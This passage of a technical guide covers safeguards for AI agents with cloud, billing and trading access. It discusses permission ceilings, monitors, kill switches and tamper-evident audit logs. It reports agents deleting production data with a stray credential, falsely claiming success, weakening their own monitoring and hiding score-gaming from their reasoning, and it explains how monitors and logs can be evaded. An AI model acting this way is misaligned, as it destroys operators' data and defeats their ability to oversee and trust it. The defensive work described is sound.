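*TerraProbe* (2026) recommends the last two rules for repairs written by AI. The second rule would catch the renamed database, as long as the apply step runs the saved plan that passed the check. If the agent runs `apply` without that saved plan, Terraform makes a new one, which may differ from the one that passed. Terraform will not run a saved plan if the state has changed since the plan was made.

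A plan that deletes nothing can still create something insecure, such as a database open to the internet. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested Terraform files written by seven models for 17 scenarios. WizardCoder-33B, a small open model, wrote valid files 77.8 per cent of the time, but none passed the security scanner Checkov. With detailed security instructions, Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov in 23.1 per cent of cases and a second scanner, Trivy, in 92.5 per cent. The gap between these results suggests that relying on either scanner alone is risky. Newer models may do better.

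Neither a plan nor a scanner shows whether a resource is in use. He and Yu's *OpenKedge* (2026) checks each proposed change against live records of traffic and dependencies between systems. In simulations, it blocked an agent from deleting a server the agent had wrongly inferred was unused, and from cutting capacity at peak load.

### Permission ceilings and separate accounts

The software that applies approved plans should hold the credential for making changes, just as the gateway keeps the bank's key from the billing agent. The platform agent needs only a read-only credential, and limiting it to that prevents it from bypassing the tests with a direct command.

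A permission ceiling guards against mistakes in granting permissions by limiting what an identity can do, whatever other permissions someone gives it. In Amazon's cloud, an action runs only if both the agent's own permissions and its ceiling allow it. If an engineer grants the agent "all actions" but the ceiling leaves out database deletion, the agent still can't delete databases. The agent must not be able to edit the ceiling, so a separate security team should control it.

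Companies can also keep production in a separate cloud account. A credential for the test account then has no access to production unless someone deliberately grants it, and an agent that confuses the two gets an error. Grigorev had mixed a new site with a live one to save 5 to 10 dollars a month, against the agent's advice.

Deciding how much access to allow below the ceiling is harder. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1 per cent of their permissions. They propose to start each agent with very little access and let it borrow more for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills over time, and stronger permissions use more of the budget. For example, reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9.

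The price also rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination, such as untrusted text, sensitive data and the power to change things or send data out. The price multiplier is 1.5 when a session has one of these three and 3 when it has two. The system never grants the third. If the platform agent has read a customer's ticket (untrusted text) and some customer records (sensitive data), it can't get permission to change a database in that session. This holds even if it gives up its access to the records, because their contents may still be in its context.

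Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the idea. They want the agent to see the prices and choose cheaper actions, but concede that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget. Separate software enforces both the ceiling and the budget, so neither depends on the model's cooperation. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) took a simpler approach, working out the permissions from each task's text when someone assigns it, and found this feasible.

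### Quotas, budgets and leftovers

The platform agent can also lose money by creating resources. If it starts 50 servers with graphics processors instead of five, at 40 dollars an hour each, they cost 2,000 dollars an hour.

A budget alert compares recorded costs with a limit, but cloud providers record costs late. Amazon updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. If the alert arrives after ten hours, the company will already have spent 20,000 dollars. The alert doesn't stop the servers unless the company sets it to trigger a shutdown, which would be just as late.

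A quota is a hard limit on how many resources of one type an account may have, and the provider checks it when a request arrives. With a quota of five such servers, the sixth request fails and the cost stays at 200 dollars an hour. Many quotas apply to each region separately, so the agent could still start five servers in each of a dozen regions. The permission ceiling should block regions the company doesn't use. It should also stop the agent from requesting a higher quota, because providers grant some increases automatically. Quotas don't limit every charge, and data transfer in particular can become expensive even when the agent creates no new resources.

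Agents also often fail to remove what they create. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as recovering a crashed server, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5 per cent of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9 per cent of those on whether the repair would last, but only 38.9 per cent of those on cleaning up. An automated judge flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as dangerous, including some destructive shortcuts. The tasks ran on CloudLab, a research testbed, so the rates could differ in a commercial cloud, where leftover resources also cost money. A company can put an expiry date on temporary resources when it creates them.

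### Deletion protection and backups

Deletion protection makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off. It would save the old order database even if the faulty plan passed every earlier check.

But an agent can turn off deletion protection before deleting a database. In Amazon's database service, the command that resizes a database can also remove this protection, so an agent with permission to resize may be able to remove it too. The policy check has to inspect the command's parameters, and the agent should have no permission to delete databases in any case.

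Backups need to be in a separate account that the agent can't reach, with a retention period that it can't shorten. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared because they belonged to the database he lost. He now keeps extra copies outside Terraform. Every night, software also builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it to check that the backup works.

Even restoring a backup can destroy data. On the hosting platform Railway, restoring a volume backup deletes every newer backup, so an agent that restored last month's copy to fix a small fault would lose all the backups made since.

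### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in a region in mainland China.

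Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people, but it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected, as The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) explains. A senior employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. It called the report of a second outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in a part of Amazon outside the cloud business.

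The two accounts of the December outage are compatible, because the employees describe what the agent chose to do and Amazon explains why it was able to do it. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment, but would have been less likely to think that was a sensible way to make a change.

A permission ceiling on Kiro that excluded deletion in production would have prevented the deletion, regardless of its operator's permissions. Amazon's published remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, should also work if the agent can't inherit permission to bypass it. After later outages in its online shop, Amazon again denied that AI was the cause, but acknowledged that its systems had let one user error spread further than it should have.

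### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment and found that a credential didn't match.
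2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment.
3. It looked for a credential and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane helped reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

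Crane published that account before Railway recovered the data, which it had done by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab says that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the delete command had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS still spent days not knowing whether a copy of its data existed.

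Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do. Crane says that every Railway token could do everything. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but admits that the set-up page didn't make the choice obvious. The delete command would have failed with a token limited to the test environment.

A delay would have made the deletion reversible. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A test on Terraform plans wouldn't have helped, because the agent sent its command directly to Railway. The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, but these didn't prevent the deletion.

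### Permissions that come with a new resource

A new server can have permissions of its own, which makes cloud agents harder to contain than agents that only pay or trade. Suppose the platform agent is allowed to create servers but not to read customer records. It could create a server, attach a role that can read the records, and run its query from there, getting the data without any change to its own permissions.

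Cloud providers already offer a partial defence. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that Amazon requires separate permissions to launch a server and to attach a role to it, and that Google requires anyone who attaches a service account to have permission to use it. A company should list the roles that the agent may attach, none of which should grant more access than the agent already has. The same limit should apply to any role the agent creates.

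Zhu and Wang propose a more general check between creating a resource and using it:

1. A broker, which is software between the agent and the provider, receives the new resource and puts it in quarantine. The agent gets no password or address for it.
2. The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do. If it can't establish an important fact, the resource stays in quarantine.
3. The broker considers the resource together with everything the agent already has. If the combination is within the limits, the agent may use the resource through the broker.

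In one example, a task is allowed to spend 20 dollars on an isolated, read-only server. The price, payment and delivery are correct, but the server arrives with an administrator's credential, so the broker doesn't release it. A spending limit wouldn't catch this, nor would it catch an agent that signs up for four free servers when it is allowed only one. A refund doesn't solve the problem, because the credential may still work afterward.

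In Zhu and Wang's tests, the system accepted all 20 legitimate cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a trial with real software containers on a local machine, none of 16 unsafe attempts started a container without authorisation. Zhu and Wang wrote the test cases themselves and launched no cloud resources. The design also needs providers that can create a resource in a switched-off state or keep it behind a gateway until the check is complete.

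### A short-lived identity for one approved action

Delegated tokens often permit a type of request for several minutes. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes creating a credential only after approval and limiting it to the approved action. If an agent wants to delete a server, the system first records the exact proposal, the server's traffic and dependencies, the relevant rules and the risk. Several evaluators then judge that record separately. In the prototype, a high-risk change needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator, such as a rule checker, a simulation and a person. The system then issues a credential that can delete only that server and expires after five minutes. It checks again for live traffic just before the deletion.

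He and Yu tested the design on 10,000 synthetic changes, of which 2,400 were unsafe. It blocked or escalated every unsafe change, with a mean delay of 58 milliseconds, not counting any human review. A policy check alone stopped 86 per cent and let 336 through because its information was stale or missing, so a check with fresh data might have come much closer to the design's result.

Another test supports the short-lived, one-action identity itself. In 300 cases, someone tried to use an approval for a different action or resource, or after it had expired. The full system refused all 300. When He and Yu replaced that identity with standing permissions, all 300 could run. They warn that the system will approve the wrong change if its rules or records are wrong, and that evaluators using the same data source may share its errors.

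### Change records for SOC 2 and DORA

Many cloud customers ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over security and related matters. The law does not generally require one. One criterion is that the company authorises, tests, approves and documents changes to its infrastructure and software. For a Type 2 report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, usually by sampling changes and asking for the evidence for each.

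The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding law for banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies, and has applied since 17 January 2025. Firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify every change to their systems in a controlled way. For the platform agent's resize, the evidence could look like this:

| Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record | The team's request and the edited file |
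| Test | The result of the same change on a copy of the database |
| Assess | The plan and the policy check's decision |
| Approve | An engineer's approval of that exact plan |
| Implement | The log of the apply step |
| Verify | The new size, and a count showing that the orders are still there |

Infrastructure as code produces much of this evidence automatically. A direct command like the one at PocketOS leaves only an entry in the provider's log, with no matching request, plan or approval. Auditors should therefore draw their sample from the provider's log, because a list of the company's own change requests would omit changes that bypassed the process.

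DORA's detailed rules require whoever approves a change to be independent of those who request and implement it. They also require a way to abort or reverse a failed change. In an emergency, a firm can act first under suitable safeguards, but it must document and assess the change afterwards. When a firm restores backups using its own systems, DORA requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the source system, so keeping the only backup on the same volume as the data would be very hard to justify.

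Neither SOC 2 nor DORA expressly requires a person to approve each routine change. A firm might approve a class of changes in advance, such as resizes between listed sizes, and use the policy check to confirm that each plan falls within that class. The firm would have to convince its auditor or supervisor that the agent can't change that check.

The paperwork can also be complete when the review was poor. If a tired engineer approves the plan that replaces the order database, despite its "1 to destroy" line, the file will still contain a request, a plan and a valid approval.

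## Monitoring, stopping and reversing actions

A wrong action that gets past the policy check and the approver may still do little damage if the company notices it quickly, stops the agent and undoes the result. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a risk framework for agents, including continuous monitoring and containment, tenth among AI security priorities for importance but fourth for cost-effectiveness.

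### What a monitor watches

A monitor is software that reads an agent's actions as they happen and raises an alarm or triggers a stop. It needs a baseline of normal behaviour to compare those actions with, such as 60 supplier payments on an ordinary working day.

| Signal | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 60 payments in a minute | A loop that keeps retrying |
| Total | Twice the usual daily sum by noon | A large payment in small pieces |
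| Unusual payee or resource | The platform agent opens a database it has never used | A wrong target or a planted instruction |
| Repeated denials | 20 refused calls with slightly different parameters | An agent looking for a way around a rule |
| Gap between report and system | The agent says it sent a refund, but the bank has no record of one | A failed call that the agent took for a success |

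Agents often report that an action succeeded when it failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by agents from eight model families. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the job was done. These false successes made up 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to explain in its written reasoning why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

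In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the agent falsely reported success in only 3 per cent of failures, compared with almost half in the airline and retail tasks. Telecom was the only domain where the customer could do this, so something else about it may explain the difference. Even so, a company can easily add such a check for most actions. For example, after the agent reports a refund, ordinary code can query the bank to confirm that the refund exists.

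### Fixed rules, statistical alarms and a second model

Monitors can apply fixed rules, use statistics to score how suspicious a run looks, or ask a second language model to read it. The published tests measure different things, so their results are only roughly comparable:

| Method | What it looked for | Share caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic fixed rules | Attacks on agents | About 70% | 29.3% of harmless runs | Not measured here |
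| Statistical detector, flagging 10% of runs | False successes | 72% | Half of its alarms | About 1 ms |
| Best second model, flagging 10% of runs | False successes | 13% | 42% of its alarms | About 4,000 ms |

The figures for fixed rules come from a replay of recorded runs that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites. The rules caught 70 per cent of attacks, but bad runs are rare in ordinary work, so most alarms would be false. If 50 of a billing agent's 10,000 monthly runs were bad, a monitor with those rates would catch 35 of them and raise about 2,900 false alarms. Staff would review about 84 alarms for every real problem they found, and would probably soon stop looking carefully.

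Narrower rules can do better, but it is hard to predict which ones will. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor that stopped an agent at its second tool or format error. This rule was right 85 per cent of the time, in a test where 56 per cent of all answers were wrong. Another rule stopped the agent if its answer contained a number missing from the data it had read. That rule was right only 24 per cent of the time, worse than stopping at random, partly because it counted list numbers and parts of dates as invented figures. The whole monitor took a median of 7 microseconds per run, so a company can test rules on its old logs with little computing time and drop the bad ones.

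The statistical detector learned from labelled runs which words tend to accompany a false success. Its lead over the second model is smaller than it appears in the table. Advani tested the models on a sample in which nearly half of the relevant runs were false successes, so flagging a tenth of that sample could catch at most about a fifth of them. A fairer comparison uses a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tasks it hadn't seen, the detector scored about 0.83, against 0.64 for the best model. Its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and used it on retail ones, or the reverse. A company would need to label 50 to 100 examples of each kind from its own work to recover most of that loss.

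The second models did badly because they took confident language as evidence that the task was complete. They were also older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic's automated reviewer caught most dangerous commands without seeing the agent's explanations, so a model may be better at judging what a command would do than whether an earlier command worked. *Agent-Sentry* reduces the number of such reviews by sending a model only the actions that its faster layers can't decide.

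A monitor that checks one run at a time cannot detect some violations. For example, the billing agent might read one supplier's confidential price list and then make an offer to a rival. The offer may look ordinary, and only a second run without the price list would show that the list had changed it. According to *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), a company can compare such runs, audit samples afterwards, or accept false alarms and review them. It can also prevent the problem by giving the agent only the information meant for that task.

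### The arithmetic of delay

The damage from a repeated error is roughly

loss ≈ rate × value × time to stop

where the rate is the number of actions per second and the value is what each one puts at risk. A trading system that sends twenty orders a second at 5,000 dollars each exposes 100,000 dollars a second, or 3 million dollars in 30 seconds. That sum is the value of the orders. If the price then falls by 2 per cent, the loss is 60,000 dollars. With payments to a fraudster, the loss can be the whole 3 million.

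A hard limit of 250,000 dollars takes effect after 2.5 seconds and 50 orders. Other ways of stopping the same system take longer:

| What stops the orders | Time | Value of orders sent |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit on the total | 2.5 seconds | $250,000 |
| A second model that takes 4 seconds to read the run | 4 seconds | $400,000 |
| A suspended Open Agent Passport, at its slowest | 30 seconds | $3 million |
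| An employee who reacts to an alert in two minutes | 2 minutes | $12 million |
| A revoked token that still has nine minutes to run | 9 minutes | $54 million |

The time needed to stop an agent includes detecting the error, deciding what to do and delivering the stop command to every system involved. Detecting an error within one millisecond is of little use if the alarm then sits in an inbox until someone reads it.

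A company can also use the formula to set a speed limit. If it can bear 250,000 dollars of exposure and needs 30 seconds to stop the agent, it can allow about 8,300 dollars of orders a second. That is fewer than two of these orders a second, which would severely restrict a fast trading strategy but would not affect an agent that makes a few trades a day.

The formula does not work when one action does all the damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database with a single command, so an alarm on the second command would have come too late. A company therefore has to prevent any irreversible action that could cause a greater loss than the company can tolerate. Deleting production data, paying a new account and sending customer records to an outsider usually belong in this group. So does any series of smaller actions that would exceed the tolerable loss before the company could stop the agent.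 Monitoring suits slower problems, such as an agent that trades too often or a cloud bill that rises over a few days.

### Inside a kill switch

A kill switch sounds like one button, but it has to do several jobs. Suppose a company's trading agent has started two other agents, one for research and one to place orders, and begins to repeat its purchases. The switch would work like this:

1. **Block new calls.** The gateway that runs the policy check refuses every further request from the agent. This is fast because it changes one setting in one place.
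2. **Revoke credentials.** The authorisation server cancels the agent's refresh tokens, and the broker disables its keys. This stops calls that bypass the gateway, although an access token may work until it expires.
3. **Cancel pending work.** The switch cancels unfilled orders, queued payments and scheduled jobs. These can run without any new call from the agent, so the first two steps don't affect them.
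4. **Stop sub-agents.** The two other agents have credentials of their own and may have started more agents. The switch needs a record of which agents came from which task. It also has to disable any software that restarts an agent after a crash.
5. **Bring the system to a safe state.** Software compares the broker's record of shares and cash with what the company intended to hold. A person then decides whether to keep the extra shares or sell them.

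If a kill switch revokes the credential needed to cancel an open order, the order stays in the market. The switch therefore needs its own credential that can cancel orders but not place them.

Products don't always cover all five steps. Robinhood, for example, offers one-tap disconnection but doesn't promise that it will cancel pending orders. EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel such orders. A company should try the switch on a test account and time each step, because the slowest step determines the exposure.

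A firm also has to decide in advance which alarm triggers which response. At a June meeting recorded in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a consortium of financial and technology firms proposed that a firm first identify the type of failure, then detect it through observable signals, collect the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and apply a containment measure chosen beforehand. If an agent sends twenty orders a second, the firm will often have to contain the failure before collecting the evidence.

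### When stopping halfway does harm

An agent may be partway through a task when the switch takes effect. A trading agent might buy shares in one company and sell another's short, so that a fall in the whole market costs it little. If it stops between the two trades, the account is exposed to the risk that the second trade was meant to offset. A billing agent might stop after the bank has paid an invoice but before the ledger shows the payment, so its replacement will find the bill listed as unpaid. A platform agent moving a shop's database might stop after shutting down the old server but before starting the new one, leaving the shop offline until an engineer finishes the move.

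Companies can build two kinds of stop. An immediate stop cuts the agent off, even partway through a step. A gradual stop blocks new tasks but lets ordinary code finish or reverse the current step. If the agent is paying a fraudster, the company should cut it off at once and correct the ledger later. If it has only chosen too large a server, finishing the move to that server is safer than abandoning it partway.

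In February 2026, some members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium worried that using a kill switch on one system could also impede payments across the financial system (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). A switch that stops only one agent, one account or one type of action is less likely to do this. If the only switch halts all payments, staff will also hesitate to use it, so the agent will run for longer before it is stopped.

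### Keeping the switch and the monitor out of the agent's reach

The monitor and the stop switch have to work even when the agent is wrong, so the agent must not have permission to change either one, including the monitor's thresholds, log files and alarm recipients. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring of their own actions.

Monitoring is hardest for a platform agent, because the monitor is itself a cloud resource. If both are in the same account, an agent that deletes unused servers could delete the monitor in a routine cleanup. The company should run the monitor in a separate account that a different team controls. The gateway can also require a regular signal from the monitor and refuse all calls when the signal stops. This stops the agent if someone turns off the monitor, but also if the monitor crashes.

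A bank or payment network can provide a switch further from the agent's reach. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, suggests that withdrawing access to networks such as Visa or SWIFT could serve as a de facto kill switch. Withdrawing access would stop an agent from spending money, but the agent could still do other damage, such as deleting a database.

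### What the Bank of England has said

Before AI agents became common, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and external human oversight, including a kill switch. Hall was giving his personal view, as reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* (2024).

The Bank of England's remarks in 2026 were more about what many agents might do together. In a 30 June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a person to oversee every agent action was unlikely to be realistic. She asked whether markets need an emergency brake, similar to a circuit breaker or a kill switch, to slow or halt all trading when faulty AI models set off a crash. The Bank is exploring this through simulations with the Bank for International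 Settlements and Germany's central bank.

Unlike a single company's switch, a market-wide switch could stop thousands of agents that are all selling the same share while each stays within its own limits. But it would also halt agents that were working properly, including those of people who urgently needed to sell.

In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, went further and called for an AI kill switch before regulation arrived, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). In November, the Financial Policy Committee said safeguards should develop as agents gain authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee warned that automated decisions could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, even when every agent works as intended.

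The committee believes the use of agents in systemically important functions is still limited. In an October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46 per cent of full-survey respondents had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. These remarks do not set a rule for a firm's own kill switch.

### Reversible, compensable and final actions

After stopping the agent, the company has to deal with what the agent has already done. It can undo a reversible action completely. It can offset a compensable action with a second action, usually at some cost. A final action leaves a loss that the company cannot reliably repair.

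| Agent | Reversible | Compensable | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | An unfilled order | A filled order, through the opposite trade | A transfer to a stranger who has spent the money |
| Billing | A draft invoice | An issued invoice, through a credit note | A payment that a fraudster has withdrawn |
| Platform | A new server size | A deletion with a recent backup | A deletion without one, or data sent to an outsider |

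An action's category also depends on the system and the time. A supplier payment is reversible until the bank releases it, may be recoverable for a few hours, and can then become final. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's customers could undo a deletion made from the dashboard but not one made through the API. Before giving an agent a tool, a company should find out how each of the tool's actions behaves in the company's own systems.

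A compensating action can also cause new damage. Suppose the agent sent ten orders for 12 shares each, but only six filled before the switch cancelled the rest. If software sells 120 shares to offset the ten orders, it sells 48 more than the agent bought. The software has to get the filled quantity from the broker before it sells. The agent that made the mistake is a poor choice for correcting it, because whatever misled it may still be in its context.

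### Delayed and provisional actions

Delaying an action gives a slow check time to prevent it. If a second model needs four seconds to read a payment request, a ten-second hold lets it block the payment instead of reporting it afterwards. A longer hold can also reveal patterns. If a company releases all its supplier payments at six in the evening, a monitor can detect that five invoices from different suppliers list the same new account.

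A delay achieves nothing if no one checks during it, and it suits supplier payments better than urgent trades or extra server capacity.

Provisional execution lets the agent do the work immediately but makes the result permanent only after a check. Databases have long done this with transactions. An agent could change 300 prices in one transaction, and code could then check whether any price had moved by more than 20 per cent. If so, the database rolls back all 300 changes before customers see them. Tether does something similar with files and network requests. In card payments, a merchant can reserve an amount first and collect it later. Refusing a purchase then only requires releasing the reservation, although the payer cannot use the money in the meantime.

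The data behind an action can change while the action is pending. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* studies guards that check for such changes just before the action becomes permanent. A strict guard blocks the agent after any change, even an irrelevant one. For example, it would block a pending refund if the customer's phone number changed, although the refund would still be correct. The guard should compare only the facts on which the action depends, such as the order's status and the amount already refunded.

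Software can't roll back an effect that has reached someone outside the system. Once a customer has read an email or another trader has filled an order, the only option is to compensate for the effect. The agent should therefore leave such steps until last. For a supplier payment, it can match the invoice, reserve the amount in the budget and draft the ledger entry before sending the bank a request. If any of these steps fails, software discards the draft and releases the reserved amount.

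## Audit records that let an action be reconstructed

Suppose a supplier calls in March to say it never received a payment the billing agent made in December. The company has to find out who asked for the payment, what the agent read, which checks the payment passed and who approved it. By then the agent's session has ended and a newer model may have replaced the old one, so the company depends on what its software logged in December.

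### A complete record of one payment

Someone who wasn't there should be able to follow the payment from request to result. For invoice 2291, at a company that requires approval above 1,500 euros, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Case | `pay-S204-2291` | Gateway |
| Principal | Finance manager, user 118 | Authorisation server |
| Agent and model | Billing agent 3.2, the exact model version and a hash of the agent's instructions | Deployment system |
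| Credential | Token number 88213, scope `payments:create`, expires 10:10 | Authorisation server |
| Instruction | "Pay the supplier invoices due this week", message 5107 | Company chat |
| Inputs | Hashes of the invoice, purchase order, delivery record and supplier file entry | Gateway |
| Parameters | 1,840.00 euros to S-204, account ending 0452, key `S204-2291` | Gateway |
| Policy and decision | Supplier payments, version 14: escalate, amount above 1,500 euros | Policy check |
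| Approver | Treasurer, user 131, who signed a hash of the parameters at 10:03:20 | Treasurer's phone |
| Result | Accepted, with the bank's reference number | Bank |
| Time | Requested 10:02:41, sent 10:03:22, confirmed 10:03:24 | Gateway |

The record contains the token's number and not the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could otherwise use it.

It is easy to leave an action's parameters out of an audit record. A draft standard from the IETF (2026) lists seven items that every audit event must contain, including the agent, the person it acts for, the requested action and the authorisation decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list doesn't include details such as the recipient. A log with only the required items could show that the agent had permission to make a payment without showing who received the money.

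The gateway should write the record in two parts, one before it sends the payment and one after. IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), another draft, pairs a signed record of the exact authorised request with a closing record. If the bank's reply never arrives, staff can identify the payment to look up because its record has no second part.

When one agent hands work to another, their records need a link. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes giving every record in a task the same trace number. Each record would also include the number of the event that led to it. An investigator could then trace a payment back to the manager's request that started it, even if three agents took part.

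### Why the agent's explanation is weak evidence

The inputs in the record are the documents the agent received, some of which may not have influenced it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but that text may not give the actual reason for the action. For example, an agent may write that it paid an invoice because the invoice matched the purchase order, but it may have paid for another reason.

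*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a suggested answer to a question. Models usually chose that answer and wrote justifications that almost never mentioned the suggestion, although they often chose differently without it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason reported relying on such hints less than 20 per cent of the time.

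Some models' written reasoning is more informative than others'. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models and found that fewer than 18 per cent of the written steps were necessary to the answer in general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks.

Training can also make a model's reasoning omit more of what the model did. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Among cases in which the model gamed its scoring, the share that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

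A company can keep the agent's written reasoning as a lead for investigators, but should look for stronger evidence before relying on it. If an invoice contains a suspicious line, for example, staff can run the agent on a test system several times with the line and several times without it. A consistent difference in what the agent tries to pay is better evidence of the line's effect than the agent's own explanation.

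### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

Anyone who can edit the log could hide a wrong payment. A hash chain makes such edits visible by storing a hash with each entry:

`h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))`

Here `r(i)` is the record in entry `i`, `h(i−1)` is the hash stored with the entry before it, and `H` is the hash function. Suppose entry 57 records a payment of 1,840 euros and someone changes the amount to 1,480. The hash stored with entry 57 no longer matches the record. If the person replaces that hash too, the hash stored with entry 58 no longer matches, because it was computed from the old one. The same happens at every later entry.

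But whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and quickly recompute all the later hashes, and the new chain will pass every check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an auditor must still trust the operator if the log is kept in the operator's own systems.

The usual remedy is to send the latest hash to someone else at regular intervals. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, suggests storing it where nobody can overwrite it or in a transparency log, an append-only register that others can check. If the company deposits the hash of entry 100 at noon, any later change to that entry or an earlier one will produce a hash that doesn't match the deposited one. An outside timestamp also shows that the entries existed by noon, so nobody can create them later and backdate them. Entries made since the last deposit remain unprotected, so a company that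 deposits a hash every hour could lose up to an hour of reliable history.

### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if that was false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and made the agent's software falsify the log as it ran. The chain verified in all 14 runs where the software left out a reply from the model, and in all 14 where it added a sentence the model never wrote.

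Logs can also have gaps when no one has tampered with them. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used program, rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. Its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

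Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered logs. The best of three models flagged 49 per cent of altered logs and 5 per cent of unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones.

Comparing the log with a second one worked much better. A separate program recorded everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, the processes the agent started and the files it changed. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The tests covered only coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method works only if the agent's software cannot bypass or edit the second log. An attacker who knew the rules could also evade them by inserting genuine sentences a second time, until a one-line change closed that gap.

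Companies often already have a second record of what their agents did. The billing agent's payments appear on the bank statement, the trading agent's orders in the broker's records, and the platform agent's commands in the cloud provider's log. The company should compare these records with its own log in both directions. A payment that appears only on the bank statement may have bypassed the gateway, and one that appears only in the company's log may never have happened.

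The comparison can disprove a claim more easily than confirm it. If the company says that a person approved every payment above 1,500 euros in March, one such payment on the bank statement with no approval in a complete approval log refutes the claim. To confirm it, an auditor has to match every payment above that amount to an approval. If the company has lost an hour of the approval log, Zhao would call a payment made in that hour undecidable rather than a violation. Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case and hasn't tested it.

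### Five rules from a deployed system

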